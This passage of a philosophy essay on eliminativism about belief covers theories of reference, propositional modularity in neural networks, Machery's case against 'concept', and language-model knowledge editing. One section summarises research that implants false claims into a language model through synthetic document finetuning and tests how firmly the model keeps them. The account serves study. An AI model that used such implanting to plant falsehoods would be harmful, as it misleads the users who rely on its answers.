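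| A condition of a whole network that clouds cause and that sends her for an umbrella, but that she cannot lose on its own | No | Yes |
| A separate stored state that clouds cause but that has no effect on what she does | No | Yes |
| Nothing that fits more than one claim | No | No |

The network and the idle state both satisfy two claims, but the network's condition is much more natural to call a belief. So we have to weigh the claims as well as count them. We might even decide that the claim about losing a belief on its own was never part of the meaning of "belief", and then the network's condition fits the definition perfectly. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, calls this the main puzzle about theoretical definitions, since nothing seems to determine which of a theory's assumptions belong in them.

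We can at least rule out a very high threshold. Nobody expected common sense to be right about everything, so if a few mistakes were enough to show there are no beliefs, eliminativism would be true but trivial. Most of our current scientific theories probably contain a few mistakes too. Stich points out that, by the same standard, probably nothing we now believe in exists, a view he calls "pan-eliminativism".

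### Words that survive their theories

Lycan rejects Lewis's account of reference in favor of the causal-historical theory that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. On this theory, someone introduces a word for a thing, and other people learn the word from them and pass it on. The word keeps referring to the same thing as long as the right sort of causal chain connects its users to the thing, even if most of what they say about it is false.

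Kripke's best-known example concerns Kurt Gödel, the logician who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In the example, Gödel stole the proof from a man named Schmidt, and most people have heard only that Gödel discovered it. If a name referred to whoever best fits the description people associate with it, people who say "Gödel" would be talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought it obvious that they would still be talking about Gödel.

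Lycan applied this idea to belief in 1988. In a passage that Bishop and Stich quote in *The Flight to Reference* (1998), he writes that the word "belief" "points dimly toward a natural kind that we have not fully grasped". He expects mature psychology to show that this kind is some sort of information-bearing inner state, which may have only a few of the properties that common sense ascribes to beliefs. Beliefs would then exist even though people had been wrong about much of their nature, just as planets exist even though Ptolemy was wrong about them.

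Ramsey and colleagues object that Lycan's view is too generous. By the same reasoning, he could say that phlogiston exists, that it is oxygen, and that chemists before Lavoisier were very wrong about it. "Demon" might likewise turn out to refer to schizophrenia.

A defender of the causal theory could reply that chemists introduced "phlogiston" for a substance that all burning things give off, not for oxygen, and that no such substance exists. This seems right, but it means that a description helps to fix what the word refers to, so we must again ask how closely a thing has to fit the description. If people introduced "belief" for the inner states that lead them to say "it will rain" and to take umbrellas, the word refers only if something in them fits that description closely enough. The causal theory makes it easier for "belief" to refer to something even if folk psychology is false, but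 it does not guarantee that it does.

### Stich's change of mind

In 1990 Stich and his coauthors still thought that the right theory of reference lay somewhere between Lycan's view and the very strict one. A year later Stich had concluded that no theory of reference was right for the terms of badly mistaken theories. Philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions about cases like Gödel's. Stich infers that a theory of reference belongs to psychology and describes the unspoken assumptions that produce these intuitions. Those assumptions work well enough for ordinary talk, but they may not settle what a term refers to in unusual cases.

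Stich suggests a thought experiment in which you choose a central term from a theory you accept and imagine scientists discovering that one claim after another in the theory is false. At each step, you ask whether the term ever referred to anything. Stich reports that most people who do this stop having clear intuitions once the theory is seriously mistaken. If only our intuitions could settle the matter, and folk psychology is as mistaken as eliminativists say, then there is no fact about whether "belief" refers to anything, and "There are no beliefs" is neither true nor false.

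Stich admitted that he lacked the data to prove this. He later asked people whether Democritus and Mendel were referring to the same things as modern scientists when Democritus talked about atoms and Mendel talked about genes. According to Cohnitz, who quotes Stich's 1996 book *Deconstructing the Mind*, Stich gave up after about a hundred responses because people agreed so little. Their disagreement fits his hypothesis, but a small, informal survey can't show that the question has no answer.

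Stich also argued that eliminativism would be uninteresting even if it were true. The causal chains that connect "Rebecca" to his daughter, "water" to water and "quark" to quarks are very different, and he thinks they have nothing in common except that we intuitively count them all as reference. We could have counted a slightly different collection of chains, which would have given us a different relation, reference*. If "belief" refers to nothing but refers* to states that many people have, Stich sees no reason to care that it doesn't refer.

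John Searle and Christopher Gauker persuaded Stich that something was wrong with this argument. It would apply equally to black holes, and whether there are black holes is plainly an interesting question. Cohnitz thinks the same objection defeats the argument that the question about beliefs has no answer. Astronomers don't find out whether black holes exist by asking people what they would say about the phrase "black hole".

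By 1996 Stich had a different complaint, which he and Bishop stated more simply in 1998. To get from "the word 'belief' refers to nothing" to "there are no beliefs", an eliminativist needs the principle that something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it. Though this principle sounds trivial, an eliminativist who accepts a description theory holds that a theoretical term refers to whatever fits most of the theory. The principle then means that something is a belief if and only if it fits most of folk psychology, which Lycan denies. Lycan's argument has the same gap. He needs the principle that something is a belief if and only if the right causal chain connects it to our word "belief", and an eliminativist has no reason to grant this. Bishop and Stich say that nobody has tried to defend either version.

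Cohnitz answers that we could choose between theories of reference by how well they handle other words, and then apply the better one to "belief". But the two theories differ most over the terms of badly mistaken theories, and Stich's respondents could not agree on those cases. In *Replies to Critics*, Stich considers whether a science of reference could correct our intuitions, as physics corrects common-sense ideas about motion, but finds that no science yet offers the sort of account an eliminativist would need.

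An eliminativist could avoid this problem by arguing only that nothing plays the role a belief has to play, without mentioning words. But we would still have to say how much of that role something must play to count as a belief.

### Surveys about Gödel

Mallon, Machery, Nichols and Stich (2009) argue in *Against Arguments from Reference* that philosophers should stop drawing conclusions about what exists from theories of reference. They rely on experiments in which they gave stories like Kripke's to American students and to Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. In one story, a man called Gödel stole the proof that arithmetic is incomplete, and John knows of Gödel only as the person who discovered it. The students had to say whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the thief or the real discoverer. Most Americans chose the thief, as Kripke would, while most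 of the Chinese students chose the real discoverer, as the description theory implies. Students within each group also disagreed. As many as 45 percent of the Americans sided with the description theory in one of the stories, and over 30 percent of the Chinese students sided with Kripke in some of them.

Perhaps, then, words refer differently for people with different intuitions. Suppose that nothing fits our description of beliefs, but that a causal chain connects the word "belief" to some inner state. Someone with descriptivist intuitions could truly say "beliefs do not exist", and someone with causal intuitions could truly say "beliefs do exist". They would not contradict each other, just as someone in New York who says "it's raining" does not contradict someone in Paris who says "it's not raining".

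Mallon and colleagues think this has an absurd consequence. If words referred differently for people with different intuitions, we would seldom know whether two people who argue about beliefs, or about anything else, really disagree. We do not know which intuitions most people have, and even philosophers may not know their own. Almost all philosophers accepted description theories until Kripke presented his cases, and then many discovered that their intuitions had conflicted with those theories all along. Choosing a theory of reference because it supports the conclusion one wants would be no better, since the theory would then provide no independent support for that conclusion.

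The experiments are weaker evidence about how "belief" refers than about how "Gödel" does. They concern people's names, and Mallon and colleagues say that further research should test whether intuitions about other kinds of words vary in the same way. A person's name can also keep referring to him despite almost any mistake about him, because somebody gave it to a particular baby. "Phlogiston" may never have been attached to a real thing in this way, and the two sides dispute, among other things, whether "belief" was.

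### Clear cases and partial revision

Ramsey, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks eliminativists can do without a finished theory of reference. We know that "demon", "black bile" and "élan vital" (a supposed life force) refer to nothing, although philosophers have no agreed account of why. They also lack an agreed account of what makes one event cause another, or what makes something a person, yet nobody gives up those distinctions. Ramsey adds that Stich's argument would be as much a problem for realists about beliefs as for eliminativists, since realists also need a difference between words that refer and words that don't.

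This is a good answer to the claim that eliminativism could never be true. If people gradually discovered that every claim in demonology was false, there might be a stage at which they couldn't say whether demons existed, but we are well past that stage. However, clear cases help eliminativists only if belief is one of them, so they have to show that what goes on in our heads is about as unlike belief as schizophrenia is unlike a malevolent spirit. If the difference is more moderate, we can't use the examples of demons and planets to decide whether beliefs exist.

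The difference may well be moderate. John Bickle and the Churchlands have pointed out that scientists often rework the concepts of a flawed theory and drop only some of its posits. Revisionary materialism is the view that this will happen to folk psychology. On this view, complete reduction and complete elimination are the ends of a continuum, and our common-sense conception of the mind will end up somewhere between them.

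Scientists might keep the toy theory's claims about clouds and umbrellas but reject its claim that a person can lose a single belief on its own. They could then describe exactly what happens in the woman at the window, and which parts of the old theory were true of her, without deciding whether to call any of it a belief. Some would keep the word and others would not, and it is hard to see what further discovery could show either group to be wrong.

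## Whether beliefs are separate inner causes

Common sense allows that a person can lose one belief and keep all the others. Ramsey and colleagues built their 1990 argument on this claim. They think folk psychology implies propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs are separate inner states with content, each able to act as a cause on its own. If a state has to meet this requirement to be a belief, and nothing in our heads meets it, then nobody has beliefs. The argument depends only on a fact about how memory works, and not on Churchland's complaints that folk psychology cannot explain sleep and has barely improved since Sophocles.

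### Alice and Inspector Clouseau

Alice wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do it from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he is there. Either reason would be enough to take her to the office, and she goes. According to common sense, which reason moved her is a question of fact. She may have gone only to see the assistant, in which case her wish to send e-mail had no effect that day.

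In the second example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Common sense again assumes that there is usually a fact about which beliefs he used, and that a belief he has held for months may have played no part in the inference.

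This assumption matters in practice. If an employer fires a worker knowing that she is often late and that she has complained about safety, a court may have to decide which was the reason.

Older psychological models of memory could represent such cases. In a semantic network, a kind of model from the 1960s and 1970s, each proposition has its own node with labeled links to the concepts it involves. A modeler can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the rest of the network. A search of the network can also end without activating that node, so it makes sense to ask whether the proposition played a part in a given search.

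### A network that learned sixteen sentences

Ramsey and colleagues built a small neural network, Network A, and argued that such questions make no sense for it. The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each input sentence as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the subject and eight for the property.

| Sentence | Subject | Property | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
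| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Dogs have legs | 11000011 | 00111100 | 1 (true) |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | 0 (false) |

Each digit switches one input unit on or off. Each connection multiplies the signal passing along it by a number called its weight. A hidden unit adds up the signals that reach it, adds a number of its own called a bias, and turns the total into a level of activity. The output unit does the same with the signals from the four hidden units.

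The training set contained ten true sentences and six false ones. Ramsey and colleagues trained the network by backpropagation, which compares the network's output with the correct one and adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the error. They stopped when the output was consistently above 0.9 for the true sentences and below 0.1 for the false ones. The network also generalized to sentences outside the training set, correctly accepting "cats have legs" and rejecting "cats have scales".

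The network contains the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it contains only that. Many weights and biases and all the hidden units help produce its answer to the sentence, and the same weights help produce other answers. For example, the seventh and eighth input units are on for every sentence about dogs and for no others. Cutting their connections would interfere with everything the network had learned about dogs, not just about their fur. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of one particular proposition played a causal role.

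They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen sentences plus "fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and nobody could point to the difference that encoded the extra sentence. Networks trained on a few more or fewer sentences would differ again. All of them would have the information that dogs have fur, but in terms of network theory they would have nothing else in common. In common-sense psychology, however, people who believe that dogs have fur are alike in a way that helps to explain what they do.

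The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because two networks trained separately can differ in many weights even if they have learned exactly the same sentences, just as two people who know the same facts have different brains. Altering one network and seeing what else changes would be a better test of whether one can add or remove a single proposition.

Network B would have passed a test of this kind. The code for "eggs" is 11001000, and its first two digits switch on two input units that are off in all the other sentences. Their eight connections to the hidden units therefore carry a signal only when the sentence is about eggs. Resetting those eight weights could make the network reject "fish have eggs" without changing its other sixteen answers. This is an accident of the code and would not work for "dogs have fur", but it shows that a proposition can be removed from a network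 even when it has no obvious place there.

### If memory works like this

Ramsey and colleagues conclude only that if the best account of human memory is a network of a certain sort, then there are no propositional attitudes. The network must spread its information widely over the weights and biases, and its hidden units must not stand for anything in particular. It must also be a rival to other psychological theories of memory, not just a description of how the brain carries out what those theories describe. A semantic network could in principle run on neurons, and then the semantic and neural models would each be correct at their own level.

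Ramsey and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether human memory meets these conditions. They also pointed out that someone who is certain that Alice has beliefs can run the argument in reverse and infer that her memory is not a network of this sort. For that reason, they expected Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two prominent critics of such networks, to welcome the argument.

Many philosophers who accepted the network as a possible model of memory still rejected the conclusion. Some thought it contained separate states after all.

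### Hidden separateness

A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses. Nobody could find the sentence by glancing at the memory, but someone who knew the system could erase it without changing the rest of the text. Perhaps a network stores propositions in a similarly hidden way. Ramsey and colleagues concede that it might, and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they reply that a critic must show that this is likely, not merely possible.

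One proposal identifies the belief that dogs have fur with the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network is given that sentence. In Network A this pattern is 21, 75, 73, 12, a point in four-dimensional space, similar to Churchland's activation vectors. But a network has only one such pattern at a time, whereas people hold many beliefs at once, including ones they are not using. For example, most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, probably without thinking of it today.

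The belief could instead be the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues agree that dispositions last but deny that they are separate causes. The same weights underlie the network's disposition to respond one way to a sentence about the hotel and its disposition to respond another way to a sentence about the train. It is hard to see what it would mean for one of these dispositions to have an effect while the other had none.

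Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, challenge this last step. They take Ramsey and colleagues to assume that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, everything else encoded in them must be active too. They offer a concrete network as a counterexample. According to Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, one can add or delete a single representation in Forster and Saidel's network, even though each representation is spread over the network.

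A critic can ask whether the features that act separately in such a network are the same ones that are spread out. If they are not, the example combines two kinds of storage and does not show that one state can be both. But Ramsey and colleagues need a general claim, that distributed storage rules out separate causes, and they have not proved it. (Ramsey later argued that such networks contain no representations at all, which would make the question of separateness idle.)

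### Whether common sense cares

Egan herself objects that folk psychology doesn't require beliefs to be separate at the level of the network. She accepts that beliefs are inner causes and that people can lose them more or less one at a time, though someone who forgets that he has unplugged the phone also forgets that he has unplugged something. But she denies that a separate cause at one level must be a separate structure at the level below. Geneticists can say that a gene causes sickle-cell anemia even if the complicated chemical structure that makes up the gene has no special significance for biochemists. Similarly, Alice's desire to see her assistant can make her go to the office even if no law about networks refers to the complicated set of weights that makes up the desire.

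Egan also doubts that ordinary people have any opinion about the matter. Children have the concepts of belief and desire by age six or seven, but there is no evidence that they have views about how the brain realizes these states. Adults who agree about what Alice believes may disagree about whether beliefs are made of neurons or of soul-stuff. So folk psychology has what Egan calls minimal commitments. It would still be false of a robot whose every movement Martians controlled by radio, because the robot's own inner states would not cause its behavior.

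Radu Bogdan reaches a similar conclusion in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*. He grants that beliefs may be separate causes in commonsense psychology, and that something in the head must therefore realize them. But this is as trivial as saying that something must realize a payment of money, and no discovery about neural networks could refute it. Ramsey and colleagues need the stronger claim that the underlying machinery is itself divided into beliefs. Discoveries about networks could refute that claim, but Bogdan sees no sign that it is part of commonsense psychology. We can truly say that David believes the sand is hot whether David is an adult, a small child or a chimpanzee, without supposing that the same sentence is in all their heads.

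Dennett's interpretivism ties beliefs to successful prediction. In *Two Contrasts*, Dennett (1991) calls folk psychology a craft, and says that the theory of it is only an ideology about the craft, which may well be false. *Dennett's Response to Eliminativism*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Hong Kong, compares someone who is good at the craft but has a false theory of it to a pilot who flies well but has the wrong theory of flight. The notes also point out that a person can believe that sheep are not ants and do not dissolve in water without ever having thought about either. Such beliefs are endless, so they can't all be stored separately. This would be true even if the brain worked like a semantic network, and defenders of such models usually say that a person stores some beliefs and can derive the rest.

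These replies make it implausible that the word "belief" commits anyone to a theory of storage. They do less to explain why Alice acted as she did. If she went to the office only to see her assistant, something must have been different from the case in which she went only to send e-mail. The difference might be impossible to describe in terms of single weights, and Egan is right that we may need a higher-level science to describe it. But if there were no difference, common sense would be wrong to think there was a fact about why she went. Dennett may be willing to accept this result, but Egan's position depends more on what scientists find, because it insists that beliefs really are causes.

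### Reasoning in words

The philosopher Keith Frankish thinks that common sense requires separate beliefs, but that we need not look for them among brain mechanisms. In *Propositional modularity*, a chapter of his book *Mind and Supermind*, Frankish (2004) argues that beliefs in what he calls the supermind meet this requirement. The supermind is conscious and usually works in language, while the basic mind below it has unconscious beliefs that come in degrees. A belief in the supermind is a commitment to use a proposition as a premise in one's reasoning.

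Suppose Clouseau says to himself, "The train is out of service, so he can't have come back on it, so he is lying." On this account, he reasoned from his belief about the train, because he used a premise about the train and none about the hotel. This is true however his neurons store what he knows about hotels and trains. He can also adopt or give up a premise on its own.

Murphy (2005), reviewing Frankish's *Mind and Supermind*, finds it plausible that separateness is a feature of our thinking in language and not of its neural basis, but he thinks Dennett could say the same without positing two kinds of mind. He also doubts that conscious beliefs are all-or-nothing, since we can feel our confidence in something fall as we hear evidence against it and rise again as we think of a rebuttal. Toribio, also reviewing the book, notes that Frankish's conscious beliefs are close to what Dennett calls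 opinions. Dennett distinguishes opinions, which are sentences a person has assented to, from the beliefs that show in what she does.

The states Frankish describes may not be beliefs. *Belief and Knowledge* argues that when a juror weighs the evidence and makes up her mind that the defendant is guilty, the result is often an intention and not a belief. If so, Frankish has found separate inner causes, but they are not the ones that folk psychology calls beliefs. His account also does not help with people who act without talking to themselves. Alice may simply have picked up her coat and gone, and most people would still think she went for one reason or the other.

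### Editing a fact in a language model

In 1990, critics doubted that networks like A and B could ever learn a few thousand propositions. Language models have since removed that doubt. They are neural networks with billions of weights, trained to predict text, and they can answer questions about a vast range of facts. Researchers can also change one fact in a language model and test what else changes, which Ramsey and colleagues did not do with Network A.

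In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find where a language model stores particular facts. They gave a model the beginning of a sentence about the Space Needle, for example, and scrambled the signals for the name so that the model no longer completed the sentence with "Seattle". Then they restored the original signals in one place at a time. Restoring them in certain middle layers often brought back the right answer, which suggested that the model stored the fact there. They could also make a model complete sentences as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome by rewriting weights in a single layer.

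A year later, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues cast doubt on the inference that a layer stores a fact if restoring that layer's activity recovers the fact. They found that editing a different layer could also change the fact, and that the results of the restoring experiments were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Being able to change a fact by editing a layer therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

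Researchers who edit models then asked whether a model that gives the new answer also changes its answers to related questions. A model that now says the capital of France is Lyon should no longer say that Paris is the seat of the French government. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of these ripple effects that used about 5,000 edits. Methods that alter a model's weights scored below 50 percent on the related facts, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

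These failures are not evidence against separateness, even if they look like evidence against belief. Ramsey and colleagues themselves say that a person can believe for a long time that her keys are in the refrigerator and still go on searching the bedroom. If a model changes one answer and leaves related answers unchanged, it may have stored the answers *too* separately to count as having a single belief about the capital of France.

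Damage to knowledge that should have stayed intact is better evidence for Ramsey and colleagues' view. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) studied eight methods of making a model forget a topic. Starting from 584 biology topics, they collected related topics from Wikipedia and generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions at different distances from the target topic. All eight methods lowered the model's accuracy most on topics close to the target, and progressively less on more distant ones. For example, removing knowledge of viruses may make a model worse at questions about allergies. The pattern was almost the same in several other models, so Rinberg and colleagues attribute it to the methods rather than to any one model.

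We would expect this if related facts share weights. But forgetting a whole area of biology is very different from forgetting a single fact, such as where the keys are, and a crude method can damage facts that a better one would spare. Edits can also have effects unrelated to their topic. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) lists differences between a model and an edited version of it. These include a tendency to turn open questions into quizzes with answer keys, and to bring up the politics of Belarus, Albania and the USSR whatever the subject. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) tries to predict an edit's ripple effects from how entangled the model's representations are.

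### Implanted facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked how far a newly implanted claim can function like a fact that a model learned in its original training. They implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson had rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

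Slocum and colleagues compared three methods. The first was to assert the claim in the prompt, using the most effective of twenty versions. The second was AlphaEdit, which builds on the technique Meng and colleagues used and makes targeted changes to weights. In the third, synthetic document finetuning, another model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted, and they trained the model on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They included the web pages to stop the model from bringing up the claim in answer to unrelated questions.

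One of the claims was that cakes bake best at 450°F, though the usual temperature is 350°F. Besides asking the model about cakes, Slocum and colleagues had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, asked it to find errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

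AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the others. Prompted models used the claim in their work but tended to abandon it under pressure. Models trained on the synthetic documents used the claim in all three kinds of task. They mostly held on to it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Slocum and colleagues also had another model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer before answering, which made almost no difference. For the most plausible claims, even a probe trained to tell implanted falsehoods from truths by the model's internal activity failed.

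These results are a problem for the argument from Network A. The training adjusted weights throughout the model, without targeting a particular location for the claim about cakes. Even so, the model acquired something that affected its code, safety advice and budgets as a belief about baking would. The method that targeted particular weights failed. The results fit Egan's view that a state can have its own effects without having its own location.

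These results do not show that the model gained exactly one belief. Each set of documents described a whole imaginary world, with supporting evidence and consequences, so the training taught a cluster of claims. The model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Anyone who thinks the model has a single inner state with the content "gravity follows an inverse cube law" has to explain why that state affected its answers in one case and not in the other. People can be inconsistent in the same way, as when a student applies a formula in an exam that she would reject if she thought about it, but then it is unclear what she believes.

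A fact in a prompt is the most separate, since one can delete the sentence without changing the model's weights, but the model also holds it less firmly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the advantages of prompting and training by training models on documents that take for granted whatever facts appear in a special part of the prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still abandoned the facts when someone challenged them over several turns, and did so more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

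### A test for Clouseau's two beliefs

These experiments all test whether researchers can add or remove a fact. They don't test the other half of propositional modularity, that one belief can act while another stays idle. To test that, researchers could teach a model that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service, check that either fact alone is enough for it to conclude that the butler is lying, and then give it both. While the model worked out its answer, they could suppress the internal activity connected with one of the facts. They would have to suppress it late enough that the idle fact could not take over, as Alice's wish to send e-mail might have done if she had not wanted to see her assistant.

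If suppressing the train fact changed the answer on some occasions and suppressing the hotel fact changed it on others, the two facts would be separate causes, even if each involved activity throughout the network. Two findings would count against separateness: that researchers could not suppress one fact without damaging the other, or that both facts always contributed and nobody could distinguish their effects. A failure to find separate causes would be weak evidence at first, because the researchers might have used the wrong methods, but it would become stronger if better methods also failed.

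Neither result would settle whether people have beliefs. Researchers build language models to produce text, not as theories of human memory, so they do not meet the last condition that Ramsey and colleagues set. But if a language model turned out to have separate causes, we could no longer infer that a brain lacks them merely because it stores many facts in the same connections.

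## Whether "concept" names one kind of thing

When psychologists speak of the concept DOG, they usually mean what people know about dogs, not a component of thoughts about them. In *Précis of Doing without Concepts* (2010), Machery argues that psychologists should stop using the word "concept". *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published this summary of his book with 26 commentaries and his response.

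Machery defines a concept of dogs as a body of information about dogs that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses by default in sorting, reasoning, understanding sentences and most other higher cognition. This definition excludes knowledge that people use only when a task calls for it, which is much of what they know. For example, people know that some cheetahs are a day old and others have arthritis, but they don't use this knowledge by default, so most agree that a cheetah can outrun a man.

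### Prototypes, exemplars and theories

Since the 1970s, psychologists have offered three main accounts of the information people store about a category such as dogs. On the first, people store a prototype, a statistical summary of typical features such as fur, four legs and barking. On the second, they store a set of exemplars, memories of particular dogs such as Fido and Rover. On the third, they store a theory containing causal and explanatory knowledge, for instance that dogs are born to other dogs.

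Suppose someone meets a hairless, three-legged dog that cannot bark. It fits her prototype of a dog poorly, but it may closely match an exemplar if she once knew a dog like it. If she knows that its parents were dogs, her theory of dogs implies that it is a dog, whatever it looks like.

Prototype models usually add up the features that match. Exemplar models usually multiply, so a close match to one remembered example counts for more than partial matches to several. Suppose an animal is compared with two remembered dogs, Fido and Rover, on four features, and each mismatch with a dog multiplies the animal's similarity to that dog by 0.2. An animal that matches Fido on all four features scores 1 for Fido. An animal that matches Fido on two features and Rover on two scores only 0.04 for each, or 0.08 in total, although it has just as many matches.

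A classic experiment supporting prototypes uses patterns of nine dots. People study heavily distorted versions of a pattern without seeing the original, then judge whether new patterns belong to the same category. They accept the original most often, then slight distortions of it, then heavy distortions, and random patterns least often. They seem to have averaged what they saw and stored the result. An amnesic patient known as E.P. could still sort such patterns, though he could not recognize items he had seen before.

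But Safa Zaki and Joe Cruz point out in their commentary that exemplar models predict the same order. The original resembles all the studied patterns fairly well, so someone who remembered only those patterns would also accept it readily. E.P.'s success is also weak evidence, because people who haven't studied any patterns can do about as well on his test by relying on short-term memory during the test.

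The evidence for exemplars includes a 1989 study in which Barbara Malt taught people to sort drawings of animals into two new categories and then gave them new drawings to sort. Under some conditions people seemed to compare each new drawing with the most similar old one, and under others to check it for features typical of a category. Malt found a priming effect, a change in response times, only when people seemed to be using the old drawings. James Virtel and Gualtiero Piccinini object that each drawing showed a typical member of a species, with nothing to mark it as a particular animal, so remembering the drawing is hardly remembering an individual animal such as Fido.

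The best-known evidence for theories comes from Frank Keil, who asked children about a raccoon that someone had altered to look exactly like a skunk without changing its insides. Younger children tended to say that it was now a skunk, but older ones said that it was still a raccoon, even though it fit the skunk prototype. The older children judged artifacts differently, saying that a coffeepot turned into a bird feeder was now a bird feeder.

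Thomas Blanchard doubts that Keil's result is evidence about concepts in Machery's sense, since the children had time to search their background knowledge. In a related experiment by Lance Rips, adults also relied on causal knowledge rather than resemblance, but other researchers failed to replicate the result when they told people to answer quickly. Machery replies that speed is only a sign that people retrieve information by default, and that the test is whether they retrieve it in every context. This is a fair clarification, but a question about surgery on a raccoon is a single, very unusual context, so the answers to it can't show what people retrieve in every context.

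### Machery's argument

The argument for dropping "concept" has three premises.

1. For most categories, people have a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory, and each accounts for some of the ways in which they sort and reason about things.
2. Prototypes, exemplars and theories have few scientifically useful properties in common.
3. If a term covers such a varied class, psychologists should drop it unless the benefits of keeping it clearly outweigh the costs.
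4. Therefore, psychologists should drop "concept" and speak of prototypes, exemplars and theories instead.

The second and third premises rely on the idea of a natural kind, a class whose members share many scientifically important properties because of a common cause. Samples of water, for example, are alike in many ways because they all consist of H₂O molecules. If concepts were a natural kind, psychologists could study some of them and expect the results to hold for the rest. Machery thinks psychologists have mistakenly assumed for decades that concepts are a natural kind. Prototype theorists and exemplar theorists each look for results that the other side cannot explain, which makes sense only if one account has to cover all concepts.

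The evidence for the first premise is stronger for theories than for the division between prototypes and exemplars. Zaki and Cruz prefer a model with one system if it fits the data about as well as a model with three, because a sufficiently complicated model can fit almost anything. Brett Hayes and Lauren Kearney think exemplar models that include prior knowledge can explain most of what is known. Machery answers with cases in which one person's stores conflict. In a 1991 experiment, Scott Allen and Lee Brooks gave people a rule that was enough to sort imaginary animals, but an animal's resemblance to one they had studied still affected their judgments. Medical students learn the causes of diseases before they see many patients, and this knowledge stays largely independent of the cases they remember later.

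These examples suggest that explanatory knowledge or an explicit rule can operate separately from resemblance. They do not show that people who judge by resemblance store prototypes and exemplars separately. Machery allows that prototypes and exemplars might feed into the same kind of process, but says that theories would still work differently from both. That may be enough for his argument, although psychologists would then need two new terms instead of three.

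David Danks objects that all three accounts are special cases of one mathematical framework, in which a concept is a network of linked variables. Machery replies that differential equations describe predator populations, nerve impulses and inflation, and nobody concludes that these are one kind of process.

### One concept with several parts

Andrea Scarantino notes that biologists keep the category of elephants even though an elephant's parts differ greatly from one another. A person's prototype, exemplars and theory of dogs may likewise be parts of a single hybrid concept.

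Machery holds that two bodies of knowledge belong to one concept only if using one makes the other easier to retrieve and they do not lead to conflicting judgments that the person regards as equally authoritative. He thinks prototypes and theories fail the second condition. He and Seppälä asked people about pairs of sentences such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Depending on the pair, between 20 and 80 percent accepted both. Machery thinks people who accepted both tomato sentences consulted a theory of tomatoes for one and a prototype for the other.

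The words "in a sense" make this result hard to interpret because they invite people to look for a reading on which the sentence is true. Machery suspects that people would also accept the sentences without those words, but he admits there is no clear evidence for this. Keil's raccoon example, by contrast, suggests a single concept. When the animal's appearance conflicted with its insides, the older children went by the insides, which is how the parts of a single concept should behave according to Machery's test. Malt's later work on water gives Machery a better example. She found that people sometimes classify a liquid by its chemical composition and sometimes by its source, use and appearance. RACCOON may therefore be one concept with several parts, while "water" expresses two concepts.

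Chad Gonnerman and Jonathan Weinberg think the test is too strict. A person's memories of different dogs can also support conflicting judgments about a new animal, so by this test each memory might count as a separate concept, and no psychologist treats them that way. Machery suggests that the judgment supported by more memories may defeat the other, but again says evidence is lacking. He is right, however, that anyone who rejects his test needs another. Scarantino proposes that bodies of knowledge are parts of one concept if they work together, for example if one affects how a person acquires the other. But what people know about animals in general affects how they learn about a new species, and ANIMAL and AARDVARK are different concepts.

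### Whether a varied class can be useful

Richard Samuels and Michael Ferreira argue that concepts are a natural kind by comparing them to metals. Gold and lead differ in many ways, but both are metals. Likewise, prototypes and theories are both stored in long-term memory, available to many mental processes, and retrieved by default. Machery replies that psychologists used these shared features to pick out what they meant by "concept", rather than discovering them by studying concepts. This is a good reply, since metals share many features that no one uses to define them.

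Other critics accept that concepts are not a natural kind but say they are a functional kind, like mousetraps. Elisabetta Lalumera describes the function as carrying information from one encounter to the next. Someone who tastes rhubarb once and finds it bitter can expect the next piece to be bitter too, whether she has stored an exemplar or a theory. Machery agrees that concepts are a functional kind but denies that every functional kind deserves a place in science.

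*How to cut a concept* (2010), a review of Machery's book, finds a tension between two of his claims. He says that useful generalizations hold only of prototypes, exemplars or theories taken separately, but also that people use several of them for a single ability, such as sorting. If people do use several, some facts about how they sort things may concern all three together.

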